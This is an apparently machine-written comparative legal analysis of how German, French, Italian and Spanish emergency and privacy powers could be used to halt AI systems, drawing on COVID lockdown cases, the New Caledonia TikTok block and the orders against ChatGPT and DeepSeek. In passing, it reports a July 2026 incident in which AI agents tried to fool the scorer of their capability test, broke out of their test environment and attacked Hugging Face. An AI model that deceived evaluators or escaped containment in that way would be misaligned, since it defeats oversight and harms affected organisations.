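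So the vague power was good enough for the first weeks, but the states sometimes used it too harshly. An AI shutdown order could easily repeat Bavaria's mistake, for example by banning all use of a model when only agents with internet access are dangerous, or by making no exception for a hospital that relies on the model. More careful drafting helps. In January 2025, a Bavarian court upheld the state's December 2020 curfews (Gesetze Bayern, 2025).

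### German powers over an AI system

The police probably have the quickest power to act against an AI system. Each state's police law has a general clause that lets officers take necessary measures against a concrete danger to public security, meaning a situation likely to cause harm soon if nobody intervenes. Public security covers people's health and property as well as breaches of the law, so an agent breaking into a hospital's computers would qualify. The worse the possible harm, the less likely it has to be for the police to act. Courts judge the police on what they could know at the time, so an order can be lawful even if the danger turns out not to have existed.

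A police officer could order a data centre in Frankfurt by phone to disconnect a server. In an urgent case, the operator would have to obey first and go to court afterwards. The police can also enlist a company that has nothing to do with the danger, but only as a last resort, and the state must then compensate it. But state police normally act only within their own state, and the clause is meant for individual dangers. Using it to ban a chatbot nationwide for months would conflict with the rule that parliament decides essential matters.

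The Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur), which regulates telecommunications and energy, announced on 29 July 2026 that it had become the market surveillance authority for the EU's AI Act (Bundesnetzagentur 2026). Simmons & Simmons' *The German AI Act Implementing Law* (2026) reports that the German statute passed the Bundestag on 11 June and cleared the Bundesrat, the chamber of the state governments, on 10 July. The statute had therefore passed but was not yet in force on the weekend when the attack on Hugging Face peaked.

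The *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) gives the agency the powers in the EU's rules on product safety checks, including the power to order a company to remove a risk or withdraw a product. The European Commission supervises general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT, so the agency deals mainly with the systems that companies build on them.

A company could delay such an order by objecting to it, because under German administrative law an objection normally suspends an order until somebody has ruled on it. The new statute removes this effect for orders from the financial regulator and for some orders about radio equipment and medical devices, but not for orders from the Federal Network Agency. The agency would therefore have to declare its order immediately enforceable and explain why. If lives, health or property are at risk, it can skip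 the explanation by labelling the order an emergency measure. The declaration and label take only a sentence, but if an official left them out, the company could object and keep the system running.

The statute also divides responsibility among several authorities. If a faulty system caused damage at a bank, a state ministry and a federal tax office, the financial regulator would usually deal with the bank and a state authority with the state ministry. The Federal Network Agency would need the finance ministry's agreement to act against the tax office. An independent panel inside the agency oversees high-risk AI in policing, border control and the courts, and ministers may not give the panel instructions. Inspectors can enter business premises outside normal hours only to prevent an urgent danger.

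The Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), Germany's cyber security agency, reports suspected security failings in high-risk systems under the AI statute, and the market surveillance authority decides what to do about them. The BSI's own law is more useful in a crisis. To avert a serious danger, the BSI can order telecommunications companies with more than 100,000 customers to block or redirect harmful traffic, or to send infected machines commands that remove specific malware. This could cut agents off from a server they were using. It would work less well against agents like those in July, whose channels kept moving between ordinary public services that millions of people need.

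The emergency articles of the Basic Law would add little. A state of defence under Article 115a requires an armed attack on Germany, or the immediate threat of one, and normally a two-thirds vote in the Bundestag. Article 91 covers threats to the existence of the state or its democratic order and lets the federal government take command of state police. Article 35 covers natural disasters and especially grave accidents, which might include a blackout caused by an AI agent. If the emergency affects more than one state, the federal government can tell other states to lend their police and can send soldiers. But the extra officers would still need a basis in ordinary law to order a model shut down.

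### Could a number trigger AI restrictions?

An automatic rule is attractive for AI because ministers may hesitate while an attack spreads, but it would have to take effect much faster than the 2021 law did. Under a rule with the same timing as section 28b, if the attack on Hugging Face had passed the threshold on 8 July, its first main day, the restrictions would have begun on 12 July, in the middle of the peak.

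Finding the right number for AI is harder. A public agency published the infection rate every day, and doctors understood how it related to deaths and full hospitals. AI has no similar measure. Capability test scores show what a model can do but not what it is currently doing, and the July agents were trying to fool the scorer of their test. Counts of AI incidents arrive late. Hugging Face, for example, disclosed the break-in only after the peak had passed.

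Counting damage would be more practical. Operators of essential services in Germany must send the BSI a first warning within 24 hours of learning of a serious security incident. Parliament could, for example, make a set of duties begin if five hospitals or utilities report an attack by AI agents within two days. This trigger would still have missed the July attack, which mainly hit one company, and it would be too slow for a single attack on the electricity grid. Victims would also have to recognise that an AI agent was responsible. An attacker who knew the rule could break into five small clinics to set it off.

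These weaknesses matter less if the trigger starts only cheap precautions. It could require data centres to preserve their records, keep an engineer on call and check whether the attack was coming from their machines. A false alarm would then cost some overtime, whereas one that switched off a widely used model could itself disrupt hospitals. It might also be unclear at that point, as it was in July, which model was responsible. Shutdowns should therefore be left to an official who can look at the evidence and limit the order to the system causing the harm.

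Parliament could copy the brake's other safeguards more easily than its numerical threshold. The duties could apply only while a Bundestag declaration was in force, but the Bundestag would have to make that declaration in advance or be able to vote within hours. The duties could also expire after a few months unless parliament renewed them. The first threshold would be largely a guess, and the Constitutional Court would expect parliament to replace it once it had better evidence.

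## France: the health emergency and the TikTok block in New Caledonia

In a grave enough crisis, the French government can take measures that no statute provides for. The top administrative court, the Council of State (Conseil d'État), has long allowed this under its doctrine of "exceptional circumstances". The government cited such circumstances when it ordered the first lockdown in March 2020. In May 2024 it relied on that doctrine alone to block TikTok in New Caledonia, a French territory in the Pacific. The court's ruling on that block is probably the closest French precedent for an order against an AI service.

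### Locking down by decree

The health minister acted first, under article L. 3131-1 of the Public Health Code, a general clause that allows any measure proportionate to a serious health threat. By 14 March 2020 the minister had closed many public premises, suspended schooling and banned gatherings of more than 100 people.

The prime minister, Édouard Philippe, went much further in a decree of 16 March. From noon the next day, people could leave home only for a short list of reasons, such as work, essential shopping, medical care and brief exercise nearby. They had to carry a document stating their reason. The ban ran until 31 March, and a second decree added a fine for breaking it. Parliament had not voted on these measures.

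The decree cited the exceptional circumstances of the epidemic, but the Council of State (Conseil d'État) later gave it a more ordinary legal basis. In *N° 439804* (2020), a ruling of 22 December, the judges held that the prime minister has a standing power to make public safety rules for the whole country, particularly in an epidemic. They considered the exceptional circumstances when deciding whether the lockdown was proportionate. They found that it was, because the virus was spreading quickly, hospitals were close to full, and there were too few tests and masks. The applicants also argued that the government could have used the 1955 law on states of emergency or the emergency articles of the constitution. This argument failed, as a similar one did in the Dolan case in England.

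The standing power would not be enough to block an online service. The Council of State has since held that the authorities need either a statute or exceptional circumstances to block one.

### The health emergency statute

The government approved the bill for the state of health emergency on Wednesday 18 March 2020. The Senate passed it early on Friday, and the National Assembly held the last debate on Sunday, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Séance du dimanche 22 mars 2020* (2020). The bill became law on Monday.

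If a health disaster was serious enough to endanger the population's health, the cabinet could declare the emergency by decree, on a report from the health minister. The prime minister could then restrict movement, ban gatherings, close premises and requisition supplies, but only to protect public health. Each measure had to be strictly proportionate and end as soon as it was no longer necessary. People who broke the rules risked a fine, or six months in prison if the police caught them more than three times in thirty days.

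The cabinet could declare an emergency for up to one month. Only parliament could extend it, after a committee of scientists had given its opinion. The government had to inform both houses of its measures immediately, but they did not vote on each one. French members of parliament therefore controlled how long the emergency lasted, whereas British members voted, often late, on the rules themselves.

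Parliament declared the first emergency itself, for two months from 24 March, so the one-month limit did not apply. In May it extended the emergency to 10 July. According to the Sénat, the scientists had unanimously advised that the measures were still necessary. The Constitutional Council, which reviews statutes, approved the power to close meeting places after noting that it did not extend to people's homes. The cabinet declared a second emergency from 17 October, and parliament extended it to February 2021 before the one-month limit expired.

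France now had three sets of rules for health emergencies, and the government admitted in an impact study for the Assemblée nationale that they fitted together imperfectly. It proposed a permanent replacement, which parliament never adopted. Parliament postponed the expiry date of the state of health emergency regime several times before letting the regime end in summer 2022.

Even if it were still in force, this statute would not cover most AI crises, because an attack on banks or the electricity grid is not in itself a health disaster. Its timetable would suit an AI law better than its trigger, because a cabinet could act within hours and parliament would have a month to decide whether the powers should continue.

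### The 48-hour procedure

Anyone who believes that a public authority is violating a basic freedom can apply to an administrative judge under article L. 521-2 of the Code of Administrative Justice. The applicant must show that the case is urgent and the violation is serious and obviously unlawful. The judge can order anything necessary to protect the freedom and is supposed to rule within 48 hours. A single judge normally decides, hears most of the argument orally and may rule on a weekend (Dutheillet de Lamothe, *Le Conseil d'Etat et le coronavirus*, 2020).

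The Conseil d'État decided its first big pandemic case in three days. Jeunes Médecins, a union of young doctors, applied on 19 March 2020 for a total lockdown, with food delivered to people's homes. Three judges heard the case on Sunday 22 March and ruled the same day. In *N° 439674* (2020), they refused the lockdown because the state could not deliver food to the whole country and hospital staff needed public transport. But they gave the government 48 hours to clarify the exemption for medical trips and to reconsider those for outdoor exercise and open-air markets. The next day, a new decree limited exercise to an hour a day within a kilometre of home. It also closed food markets unless the prefect, the state's local representative, allowed them to open.

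The judges confirmed in this case that they can also step in when the authorities fail to act and people's lives are in clear and imminent danger. If AI agents were disabling hospitals, patients could use the same procedure to ask for a shutdown order. The judge would have to consider what the authorities could do and what they had already done.

Religious groups used the procedure repeatedly, and their success depended on the state of the epidemic. When the first lockdown ended on 11 May 2020, the government kept its ban on gatherings in places of worship, except for funerals of up to 20 people. The interior minister defended the ban by citing a February religious gathering of more than a thousand people near Mulhouse, where many had caught the virus. On 18 May a judge at the Conseil d'État answered that this event was not typical of religious services and predated any precautions. The government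 already allowed groups of up to ten in other public places. Difficulty in writing safety rules was not the reason for the ban, and some religious bodies had proposed such rules weeks earlier. The judge found the ban disproportionate and gave the prime minister eight days to change it. An AI shutdown order could fail for a similar reason if the company had already offered a narrower fix that the government had ignored.

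On 7 November, during the second lockdown, the judge refused to suspend similar restrictions. Infections had risen sharply despite earlier measures, people could still visit places of worship alone, and the restrictions were due to end with the emergency on 16 November unless parliament extended it, according to the Conseil d'État's *Exercice des cultes* (2020).

Parliament extended the health emergency. At the end of November 2020 the government allowed religious services again but limited them to 30 people, regardless of the size of the building. Catholic groups challenged the limit on 26 and 27 November, and a Conseil d'État judge heard them on Saturday and ruled on Sunday. New infections had fallen by 38% in a week, although almost 3,900 people were still in intensive care. In *Nos 446930, 446941, 446968, 446975* (2020), the judge accepted that some limit was necessary but found a fixed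 number disproportionate, since shops only had to provide eight square metres per customer. The judge gave the government three days to replace the limit.

### How the government blocked TikTok

Riots broke out in New Caledonia on 13 May 2024, while the French parliament was considering a constitutional amendment to change who could vote in the territory's elections. Armed groups attacked shops, homes and public buildings, put up roadblocks and fought people who tried to get through. Prisoners mutinied in Nouméa, the capital. By 23 May, six people had died and more than 170 had been hurt. The death toll later reached at least 13, and the damage exceeded €2 billion, according to Modern Ghana's *Protest ban lifted in New Caledonia*.

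Gabriel Attal, by then prime minister, decided on 14 May to cut off TikTok in the territory, on the ground that people were using it to organise and encourage the violence. New Caledonia's public post and telecoms office helped put the block in place the next day. After riots on the mainland in 2023, President Macron had already told a meeting of mayors that the state might need to cut off social networks, although the government then played this down, according to The Local. Islands Business (2025) reported that critics called Attal's order the first complete block of a social network by an EU country.

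Prime Minister Attal announced the block on 15 May without publishing a written order, and it was unclear who had made the decision or under what power. The government declared a state of emergency in New Caledonia that evening, Paris time. The 1955 law on states of emergency lets the interior minister cut off online services that incite or glorify terrorism. The Human Rights League therefore assumed the interior minister had made the decision and sued over it, and La Quadrature du Net, a digital rights group, thought the 1955 law was probably the legal basis. On 20 May Attal told the court that he was relying only on exceptional circumstances.

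The two groups and three individuals had applied for interim relief on 17 May under the 48-hour procedure. The judge heard them on 21 May and rejected their applications two days later, in the Conseil d'État's *Décision n° 494320* (2024). He found no urgency, so he did not decide whether the block was lawful. The claimants had argued that such a serious violation of free expression was urgent in itself, but had not shown that the block was causing them any particular harm. Other social networks, newspapers, television and radio were still available. The government had also promised to lift the block as soon as the unrest ended, and argued that the block had already helped to calm the situation.

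The state of emergency ended after twelve days, the longest it could last without a vote in parliament. TikTok stayed blocked for more than 24 hours afterwards, according to La Quadrature du Net's *TikTok censorship in New Caledonia* (2024). Attal lifted the block on 29 May, two weeks after it began.

### The judgment of 1 April 2025

The same groups and individuals had also asked the Council of State to annul the decision, a process that takes much longer than interim relief. They won ten months after the block ended, and the court awarded them €9,000 in costs.

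The claimants lost on their main argument, that the block had no legal basis. The Conseil d'État's *In exceptional circumstances, the government may temporarily suspend access* traces the doctrine of exceptional circumstances back to the First World War. The claimants objected that human rights treaties allow limits on free expression only if the law provides for them. The judges replied that case law this well established was predictable enough to count as law. They also held that the government could use the doctrine during a state of emergency, as long as neither the 1955 law nor ordinary law offered an adequate measure.

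Verfassungsblog's *The (TikTok) Ban Is Dead, Long Live the Ban* (2025) warns that the ruling could greatly expand the government's emergency powers and undermine the rule of law. The concern seems justified. When Parliament amended the 1955 law in 2015, it considered the blocking of online services and let ministers use it only against terrorist content. The judges have now allowed a prime minister to go beyond that limit, though under strict conditions.

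The conditions appear in the Conseil d'État's *Nos 494511, 494583, 495174* (2025). The judges held that free expression includes access to online services, so the authorities normally need a statute to cut one off. In exceptional circumstances they can do it without a statute if:

- the events are particularly grave and existing law offers no adequate response
- cutting off the service is indispensable
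- no less restrictive technical measure is immediately available
- the interruption is temporary and lasts no longer than it takes to find such a measure and put it in place

The judges accepted that Attal had good reason to suspend TikTok at first. Users were posting calls for violence, the app's algorithms were spreading them very quickly, and no other technical solution was ready. But he blocked the whole service for as long as the unrest continued. The judges held that he should have blocked it only for the time needed to look for a narrower measure, such as switching off certain features with TikTok's help. The government's promise to lift the block when the unrest ended had helped its case in May 2024, but this time the government lost because it had set no other limit.

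### Applying the test to a chatbot or an AI agent service

Suppose AI agents from a commercial service are locking French hospitals out of their records, and the prime minister orders internet providers to block the service.

The events would probably be serious enough to count as exceptional circumstances. The judges' definition covers events that immediately endanger people's health or their access to essential services, or that seriously disturb public order. It also covers events that prevent public authorities from working normally, so an agent corrupting the tax records might qualify more easily in France than under Britain's fixed list of harms. The break-in at Hugging Face would not have qualified. As in Britain, a warning about a future model would not be enough.

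The government would also have to show that existing law could not deal with the attack. The 1955 law would rarely help, because its blocking power covers the glorification of terrorism and not, for example, an AI agent breaking into a hospital's systems. Italy's data protection regulator has used its ordinary powers against ChatGPT, and EU law provides some powers over large platforms. The prime minister could not rely on exceptional circumstances if a regulator could stop the harm in time, but probably could if the regulator's procedure took several weeks. Any new French law on stopping AI systems would limit when the government could use the doctrine, so parliament would need to make sure that the new power was fast enough.

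The government could more easily show that blocking a chatbot was indispensable than that blocking an agent service was. If thousands of people in France were using a chatbot to plan sabotage, blocking it would stop most of them. Blocking an agent service would only keep people in France from starting new agents, and a judge might reasonably ask what that achieved against agents already running abroad. Since the doctrine allows any indispensable measure, the prime minister could instead order a French data centre to disconnect the machines the agents were using.

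The government would probably have the most trouble with the search for a less restrictive measure, because AI services are easy to restrict in part. A provider can suspend some accounts, or stop its agents from browsing the web and running code while keeping the ordinary chatbot available. Officials should therefore call the provider before the prime minister signs the order and keep a record of its answer. The Human Rights League complained that, before the block, nobody had asked TikTok to remove violent posts. The government would have a stronger case for blocking everything if the provider did not respond or, like OpenAI in July 2026, did not know that its agents were responsible.

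The condition Attal failed to meet, the time limit, is the easiest to meet. An order could block the service for 72 hours while the provider tests whether cutting the agents' internet access stops the attack, and allow renewal only if the test fails. The judges set no maximum length, so if the model itself were dangerous and nobody could find a partial fix, the block might last for months while the search continued. But a complete block can only be provisional, so a permanent ban would need a statute.

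These conditions also may not apply to every AI service, because the judges wrote them for services that communicate with the public online. A public chatbot probably counts as one, but an agent that works inside a company's own systems may not. An order against such an agent would still have to be indispensable under the general doctrine.

An AI company would have a better chance of interim relief than the claimants in the TikTok case, which TikTok itself did not join. A company losing all its French customers could show concrete harm, and so could a clinic that relied on the service to write its medical notes. The judge would weigh that harm against the public interest in stopping the attack, and would probably leave a short block in place if hospitals were still under attack. Parliament would have no vote, however long the block lasted.

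## Italy: rule by decree and the order against ChatGPT

On 30 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. OpenAI then closed ChatGPT to Italian users for four weeks. This remains the most complete European example of a regulator quickly halting a major AI service, and the authority acted under ordinary privacy law. Italian ministers can also make new law unusually quickly, a power they used in 2020 to lock down the country.

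### Three layers of pandemic rules

The Italian constitution provides for special government powers only in war, so ministers began with the civil protection law, which Italy normally uses for earthquakes and floods. On 31 January 2020 the cabinet declared a six-month national emergency under this law. This allowed the head of the civil protection department to issue orders that departed from existing legislation, for example to buy equipment faster. The declaration did not clearly give anyone the power to confine the population.

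For that, the government used a decree-law, a government act with the force of statute, which Article 77 of the constitution allows in extraordinary cases of necessity and urgency. *Governments as Covid-19 Lawmakers in France, Italy and Spain* (Griglio, 2020) explains that the government must send the decree-law to parliament immediately, and both houses then have 60 days to convert it into an ordinary law. They can amend it, whereas Spain's lower house must first accept or reject a decree-law as a whole. If Italy's parliament does not convert the decree-law in time, it loses its effect from the day it began, though parliament can settle what happens to anything people did under it. In 1996 the Constitutional Court stopped governments from reissuing decree-laws that had lapsed.

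In practice, Italian governments use decree-laws routinely. Griglio reports that they made up 34% of legislation in the parliament elected in 2018, or about 1.6 a month. The government used confidence votes to pass 45% of them, which prevents members from voting on individual amendments.

The third layer was the prime ministerial decree, which the prime minister signs alone and ranks below a statute. The decree-laws let the prime minister impose restrictions this way. Vedaschi and Graziani (2023), in *New Dynamics of the "Post-COVID-19 Era"*, call these decrees the main tool of Italy's pandemic response and say they were only "loosely based" on the decree-laws. Parliament did not vote on the prime minister's decrees before or after they took effect. In Vedaschi and Graziani's view, the prime minister held an unprecedented concentration of power for almost all of the pandemic's first year.

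### The blank cheque and its correction

The first decree-law, of 23 February 2020, listed measures such as travel bans and school closures for towns where somebody had caught the virus from an unknown source. Article 2 also allowed the authorities to adopt "further" measures, without saying what these might be or where they could apply. Constitutional lawyers called this a blank cheque. The constitution allows only a law to limit freedom of movement, for reasons of health or security, and a law that permits any measure places almost no limit on the authorities who apply it. German critics made much the same complaint about Germany's general clause.

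Parliament converted the decree-law into ordinary law after eleven days. On 9 March the prime minister, Giuseppe Conte, extended northern Italy's restrictions to the whole country, starting the next morning. The first national lockdown in Europe relied on a decree-law that ministers had written mainly for outbreaks in individual towns.

A second decree-law, of 25 March, replaced most of the first and set out a closed list of 29 kinds of measure, almost eight months before Germany adopted a similar list. Each measure had to be proportionate to the risk and could last at most 30 days, although the prime minister could renew it until the end of July. The prime minister had to send every decree to parliament by the day after its publication, and the government had to report to parliament every fifteen days. When parliament converted this decree-law in May, it added that ministers should normally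 explain their drafts to the two houses first, so that members could comment. Parliament still had no vote on the prime minister's decrees. From spring 2021 a new government under Mario Draghi put most restrictions directly into decree-laws, which parliament did vote on.

### What the Constitutional Court decided

In December 2020 Valle d'Aosta, a small Alpine region, passed a law that let it relax the national pandemic restrictions. The Constitutional Court suspended the law in January until it could hear the case, the first time it had ever suspended a statute. In Judgment 37 of 2021 it struck down the law's main provisions, because the constitution gives the national parliament sole responsibility for "international prophylaxis", meaning protection against diseases that cross borders. That reasoning would not apply to an AI attack, but the constitution also reserves public order and national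 security to the national level, so a region probably could not exempt itself from an AI shutdown order either.

Judgment 198 dealt with the prime minister's decrees. A man in Frosinone had received a €400 fine for leaving home in April 2020, and the local judge asked the Constitutional Court whether the two decree-laws had unlawfully handed parliament's legislative power to the prime minister. The court found that the corrected second one had not, because it defined the possible measures, limited their duration and required proportionality. The prime minister had only chosen among those measures and applied them, as an administrator does. The court refused to examine the first decree-law because the fine did not depend on it, so it has never ruled on that law's open-ended grant of power.

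### A decree-law for an AI crisis

In one evening, an Italian cabinet could adopt a decree-law creating a new power to shut down AI systems. The president of the republic would have to sign the decree-law, which could take effect as soon as it appeared in the official gazette. British ministers would first have to show that the crisis involved a harm listed in the 2004 Act, and a German government would need a vote in the Bundestag. An Italian government would only have to show necessity and urgency, which should be easy if AI agents were already disabling hospitals.

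Going by Judgment 198, the text should list the orders ministers may give, such as suspending an account, disconnecting a server or blocking a website, and set a maximum duration for each. Merely allowing "any measure needed to stop a dangerous AI system" would repeat the mistake of February 2020. Officials could prepare such a list now.

The 60-day deadline creates a risk for companies that obey. If a data centre in Milan switches off a customer's machines and parliament then fails to convert the decree-law, the shutdown retroactively loses its legal basis and the customer might sue. Parliament could pass a law to protect the data centre, but the data centre could not count on that when it received the order.

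Italy also has a narrower power already in force. Under a 2019 decree-law on cyber security, which parliament converted into law, the prime minister can order the deactivation of equipment or products used in a vulnerable network if there is a serious and imminent risk to national security. The order must be indispensable and may last only as long as the risk requires. The prime minister could use this power to remove a compromised AI agent from an electricity company's systems. It would be less suited to withdrawing a chatbot from the public, since it concerns weaknesses in networks rather than harmful services.

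### The order against ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023 a software fault showed some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's conversations. It may also have exposed subscribers' names, email addresses and the last four digits of their payment cards. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali (the Garante), read about the leak in the press, opened an investigation and issued its order against ChatGPT ten days after the leak.

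The order was based on Article 58 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. This article gives every national data protection authority the same powers. An authority can demand information, order a company to change how it uses personal data, or impose a "temporary or definitive limitation", which can amount to a complete ban. A company that disobeys risks a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

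The leak prompted the investigation, but the order hardly depended on it. Liguori and Foco (2023) list four findings in *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation of the processing*. OpenAI did not tell people it was collecting their data, and it had no proper legal basis for training its models on that data. ChatGPT sometimes gave false information about people. OpenAI did not check users' ages, although its own terms excluded children under 13.

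Pasquale Stanzione, the authority's president, signed the order alone. The authority's internal rules allow this when a matter is too urgent to wait for the rest of its four-person board. The board must then confirm the order at its next meeting, within 30 days, or it loses its effect from the start, according to the translated text in Diffchecker's *Provvedimento del 30 marzo 2023*. This works like a small decree-law, because the order takes effect before a larger body votes on it. The board confirmed the order on 8 April.

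The lawyer Carlo Blengino objected, in a mailing-list message that Benedetto (2023) answered, that the order did not explain why it was so urgent. He had a point, since ChatGPT had been available for four months and most of the faults had existed since its launch. The order mentioned that children could receive unsuitable answers, but it did not explain why the board could not meet first.

The order prohibited OpenAI from processing the personal data of people in Italy, effective on receipt. It did not require the company to switch off a model, but a chatbot can hardly run without processing its users' data, so OpenAI blocked access from Italy. ChatGPT continued to operate as normal everywhere else.

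### How ChatGPT came back

OpenAI offered to meet the authority on 3 April, and its managers spoke to the board by video two days later. On 11 April the board agreed to suspend the order if OpenAI met a set of conditions, which appear in Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023). There were nine, and OpenAI had to meet the first seven by 30 April before the suspension took effect. It had to:

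- publish a notice explaining how it used people's data to train its models
- let people who did not use ChatGPT object to the use of their data
- let people have false information about them corrected or, if that was technically impossible, deleted
- show users the privacy notice before they signed up
- stop relying on its contract with users as the legal basis for training on their data
- let users object to that training if OpenAI relied on its own "legitimate interest" instead
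- ask all users in Italy for their age

The last two conditions had later deadlines. OpenAI had to submit a plan for proper age checks by 31 May and run a public information campaign by 15 May.

On 28 April OpenAI reported that it had met the first seven, and ChatGPT returned to Italy. But according to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), OpenAI said it was still researching how to correct false information, and offered people a form and an email address instead. The age check relied on whatever date of birth a user typed in.

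Even so, Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) credits the order with concrete changes to a product that hundreds of millions of people used. OpenAI had a strong reason to cooperate, since it was losing a large market and other European regulators were opening their own investigations. It also knew how to fix most of the problems. A privacy notice, for example, takes days to write. But a company whose agents had learned to break out of their test environment might need months to find a solution, and a regulator could not easily check whether it had worked.

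### The fine and the Rome judgment

In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month information campaign in the Italian media. By then OpenAI had an office in Ireland. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", the authority in the country where a company has its main EU office normally leads on cross-border cases. The Irish authority formally recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary on 15 February 2024, a few weeks after the Garante began the proceedings that led to the fine.

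OpenAI challenged the decision in a Rome court. In March 2025 the judge suspended the fine on condition that OpenAI provided a bank guarantee for the full amount, and a year later she annulled the whole decision. She ruled only on whether the Garante still had the authority to decide the case, not on whether OpenAI had broken the law (Tribunale di Roma, 2026). The Garante argued that it could punish violations that had ended before February 2024, and it had sent Ireland the file on those that were continuing. The judge rejected this distinction, relying on a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities. Under that opinion, a pending case moves to the lead authority if the company sets up its main EU office before the final decision.

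Christakis and Monga (2026), in *Establish, Then Escape?*, argue that this leaves nobody able to punish OpenAI for what it did at ChatGPT's launch. They doubt that Ireland can take over a case about conduct that ended before OpenAI had an Irish office. If they are right, a company could launch a service from abroad, open an EU office once regulators start investigating, and avoid the fines.

That would weaken deterrence, but it matters less in an emergency. The case did not concern the March 2023 order, which had already achieved its purpose. The judge also noted that the GDPR still lets national authorities take their own urgent measures.

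### Acting alone for three months

In 2023 the Garante could act on its own because OpenAI had no recognised main office in the EU. Today it would normally have to leave such a case to the Irish authority or use Article 66, which lets any authority concerned skip the usual cooperation procedure in exceptional circumstances if it sees an urgent need to protect people's rights. The measure takes effect immediately, but it applies only in that authority's country and must have a set end date within three months. The authority must tell its counterparts, the Board and the European Commission what it has done and why.

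To keep the measure in place longer or extend it to other countries, the authority can ask the Board for an urgent binding decision, which the Board should take within two weeks by simple majority. Norway, which also applies the GDPR, went through the whole procedure in 2023. Its authority banned Meta from showing Norwegian users ads based on tracking their behaviour, and fined the company a million kroner a day when it did not comply. Before the three months were over, the Board told Ireland to impose the ban across the European Economic Area.

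The block on ChatGPT lasted four weeks, well within the three-month limit. The order's failure to explain the urgency would be a bigger problem now, because Article 66 requires urgency and a court could annul an order that did not justify it. The Garante would have to explain, for instance, that a chatbot was publishing private conversations that day and that the Irish authority could not stop it in time.

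The Irish authority can also act quickly. In August 2024 it asked the Irish High Court to stop X from using Europeans' public posts to train its chatbot, Grok. Cross-Border Data Forum reports that X agreed to stop this permanently, and the case ended the following month.

### DeepSeek ignored the order

The Garante used the same power even faster in January 2025, against the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek. On 28 January it asked the two companies behind the service for information. They answered the next day that they did not operate in Italy, that the GDPR did not apply to them, and that they had removed their app from Italian app stores. On 30 January the Garante's board prohibited them from processing the data of people in Italy.

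Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) lists the violations: the companies had not cooperated with the authority, their privacy policy was incomplete and only in English, they stored the data in China without proper safeguards, and they had no representative in the EU. The order is oddly worded, since it imposes a "definitive" limitation while the investigation continues.

According to ThePrint, DeepSeek's app disappeared from the Italian app stores before the order but still worked for people who had already installed it. The website also remained open. The Garante wrote to an association of internet providers about the violations, but no law allowed it to make them block the site. Italian law does allow blocking for pirated football and illegal gambling. Longo's *Deepseek, here's how the Privacy Guarantor wants to block it (for real)* quotes the Garante as telling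 the newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore that without a blocking power "it becomes impossible to enforce our measures".

In December 2025, almost a year after another Italian authority had banned DeepSeek, a decision by the competition authority, AGCM (2025), described its website as accessible from Italy. Officials had tested the chatbot in Italian on 10 December, and it answered. This contradicts Cross-Border Data Forum's description of DeepSeek as "effectively excluded from the Italian market". The decision closed an investigation into whether DeepSeek properly warned users that its answers could be wrong. DeepSeek promised to show its terms in Italian to anyone with an Italian internet address, and by April 2026 it had added permanent warnings in Italian, according to AGCM's *The Italian Competition Authority secures transparent information on "hallucination" risks* (2026).

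In the same case, regulators disagreed over which of them was responsible. The communications authority said that DeepSeek worked like a search engine and so came under the EU's Digital Services Act, which it enforces in Italy. AGCM disagreed, because the chatbot searches the web only if a user switches that function on. The Garante had hoped the communications authority would help block the site, and in a crisis a dispute like this could easily last longer than the attack.

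The order against ChatGPT took the service offline, while the order against DeepSeek mostly did not, though the two had almost the same legal effect. OpenAI wanted to stay in Europe, so it could not ignore a European regulator. DeepSeek had no office there, charged users nothing and denied that the law applied to it. To stop such a company, an Italian government would need a power over internet providers, which it could create by decree-law. Even then, DeepSeek's open-weight models would keep running on other people's machines.

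### What a privacy power can reach

Almost every public chatbot processes personal data, so a data protection authority can usually find a reason to investigate one. Since a chatbot cannot work without its users' data, an order to stop processing that data also stops the service. Such an order suits a chatbot that is leaking private conversations or an app that produces fake nude pictures of real people. It could also help against a surge of faked videos of candidates before an election, which Britain's Civil Contingencies Act does not cover.

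However, the Garante can act only against a violation of privacy law. A chatbot could follow every rule on personal data while explaining to users how to make a dangerous virus. The Garante might find a fault in the chatbot's privacy notice and use that to take it offline, but a court could annul the order if it found that the Garante had used its power for a purpose other than protecting privacy. The company could also correct the notice within a week, and the Garante would then have no grounds to keep the service closed, even if the chatbot was still giving the same dangerous answers.

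If AI agents attacked a hospital's records and locked doctors out of patient files, that would be a breach of data security and so clearly within the authority's remit. But the authority can most easily reach the hospital, and ordering it to stop processing patient data would only make things worse for the doctors. The order would need to reach whoever was running the agents. During the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, nobody outside OpenAI could have identified who that was. An order that protected only people in Italy would also not require the operator to stop the agents elsewhere.

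The Garante can do more when the computers are in Italy. The GDPR applies to companies that process data on somebody else's behalf, which often includes cloud providers. If a cloud company in Milan were hosting a program stealing medical records, the Garante could order the company to stop that processing at once, even if its customer was anonymous or abroad. The company would have staff and assets in Italy, so it would have good reason to obey.

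## Spain, the Netherlands and the Czech Republic: challenges to the legal basis

In 2020 and 2021, courts in Spain, the Netherlands and the Czech Republic ruled that their governments had used the wrong law to restrict movement during the pandemic. Spain's Constitutional Court accepted that the lockdown had been necessary, and in 2024 it abandoned the reasoning behind its ruling. A Dutch appeal court reversed the Dutch ruling after ten days. A minister who wanted to stop an AI system could face the same kind of challenge, with much less time to find a better law.

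### Spain's three states of emergency

Article 116 of the Spanish constitution provides for three states of emergency, and a 1981 law sets out when the authorities can use each.

| State | Who decides | Time limit | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | The government, which must inform Congress immediately | 15 days, unless Congress extends it | Disasters, epidemics, shortages of basic goods and some breakdowns of essential services |
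| Exception | The government, after Congress has authorised it | 30 days, plus a possible 30 more | Disruption of rights, institutions, essential services or public order that ordinary powers cannot repair |
| Siege | Congress, by absolute majority, on the government's proposal | Set by Congress | Insurrection, or force against the country or its constitution |

In Spain, only the states of exception and siege allow the authorities to suspend constitutional rights such as free movement. Congress, the lower house, must approve either one before it starts.

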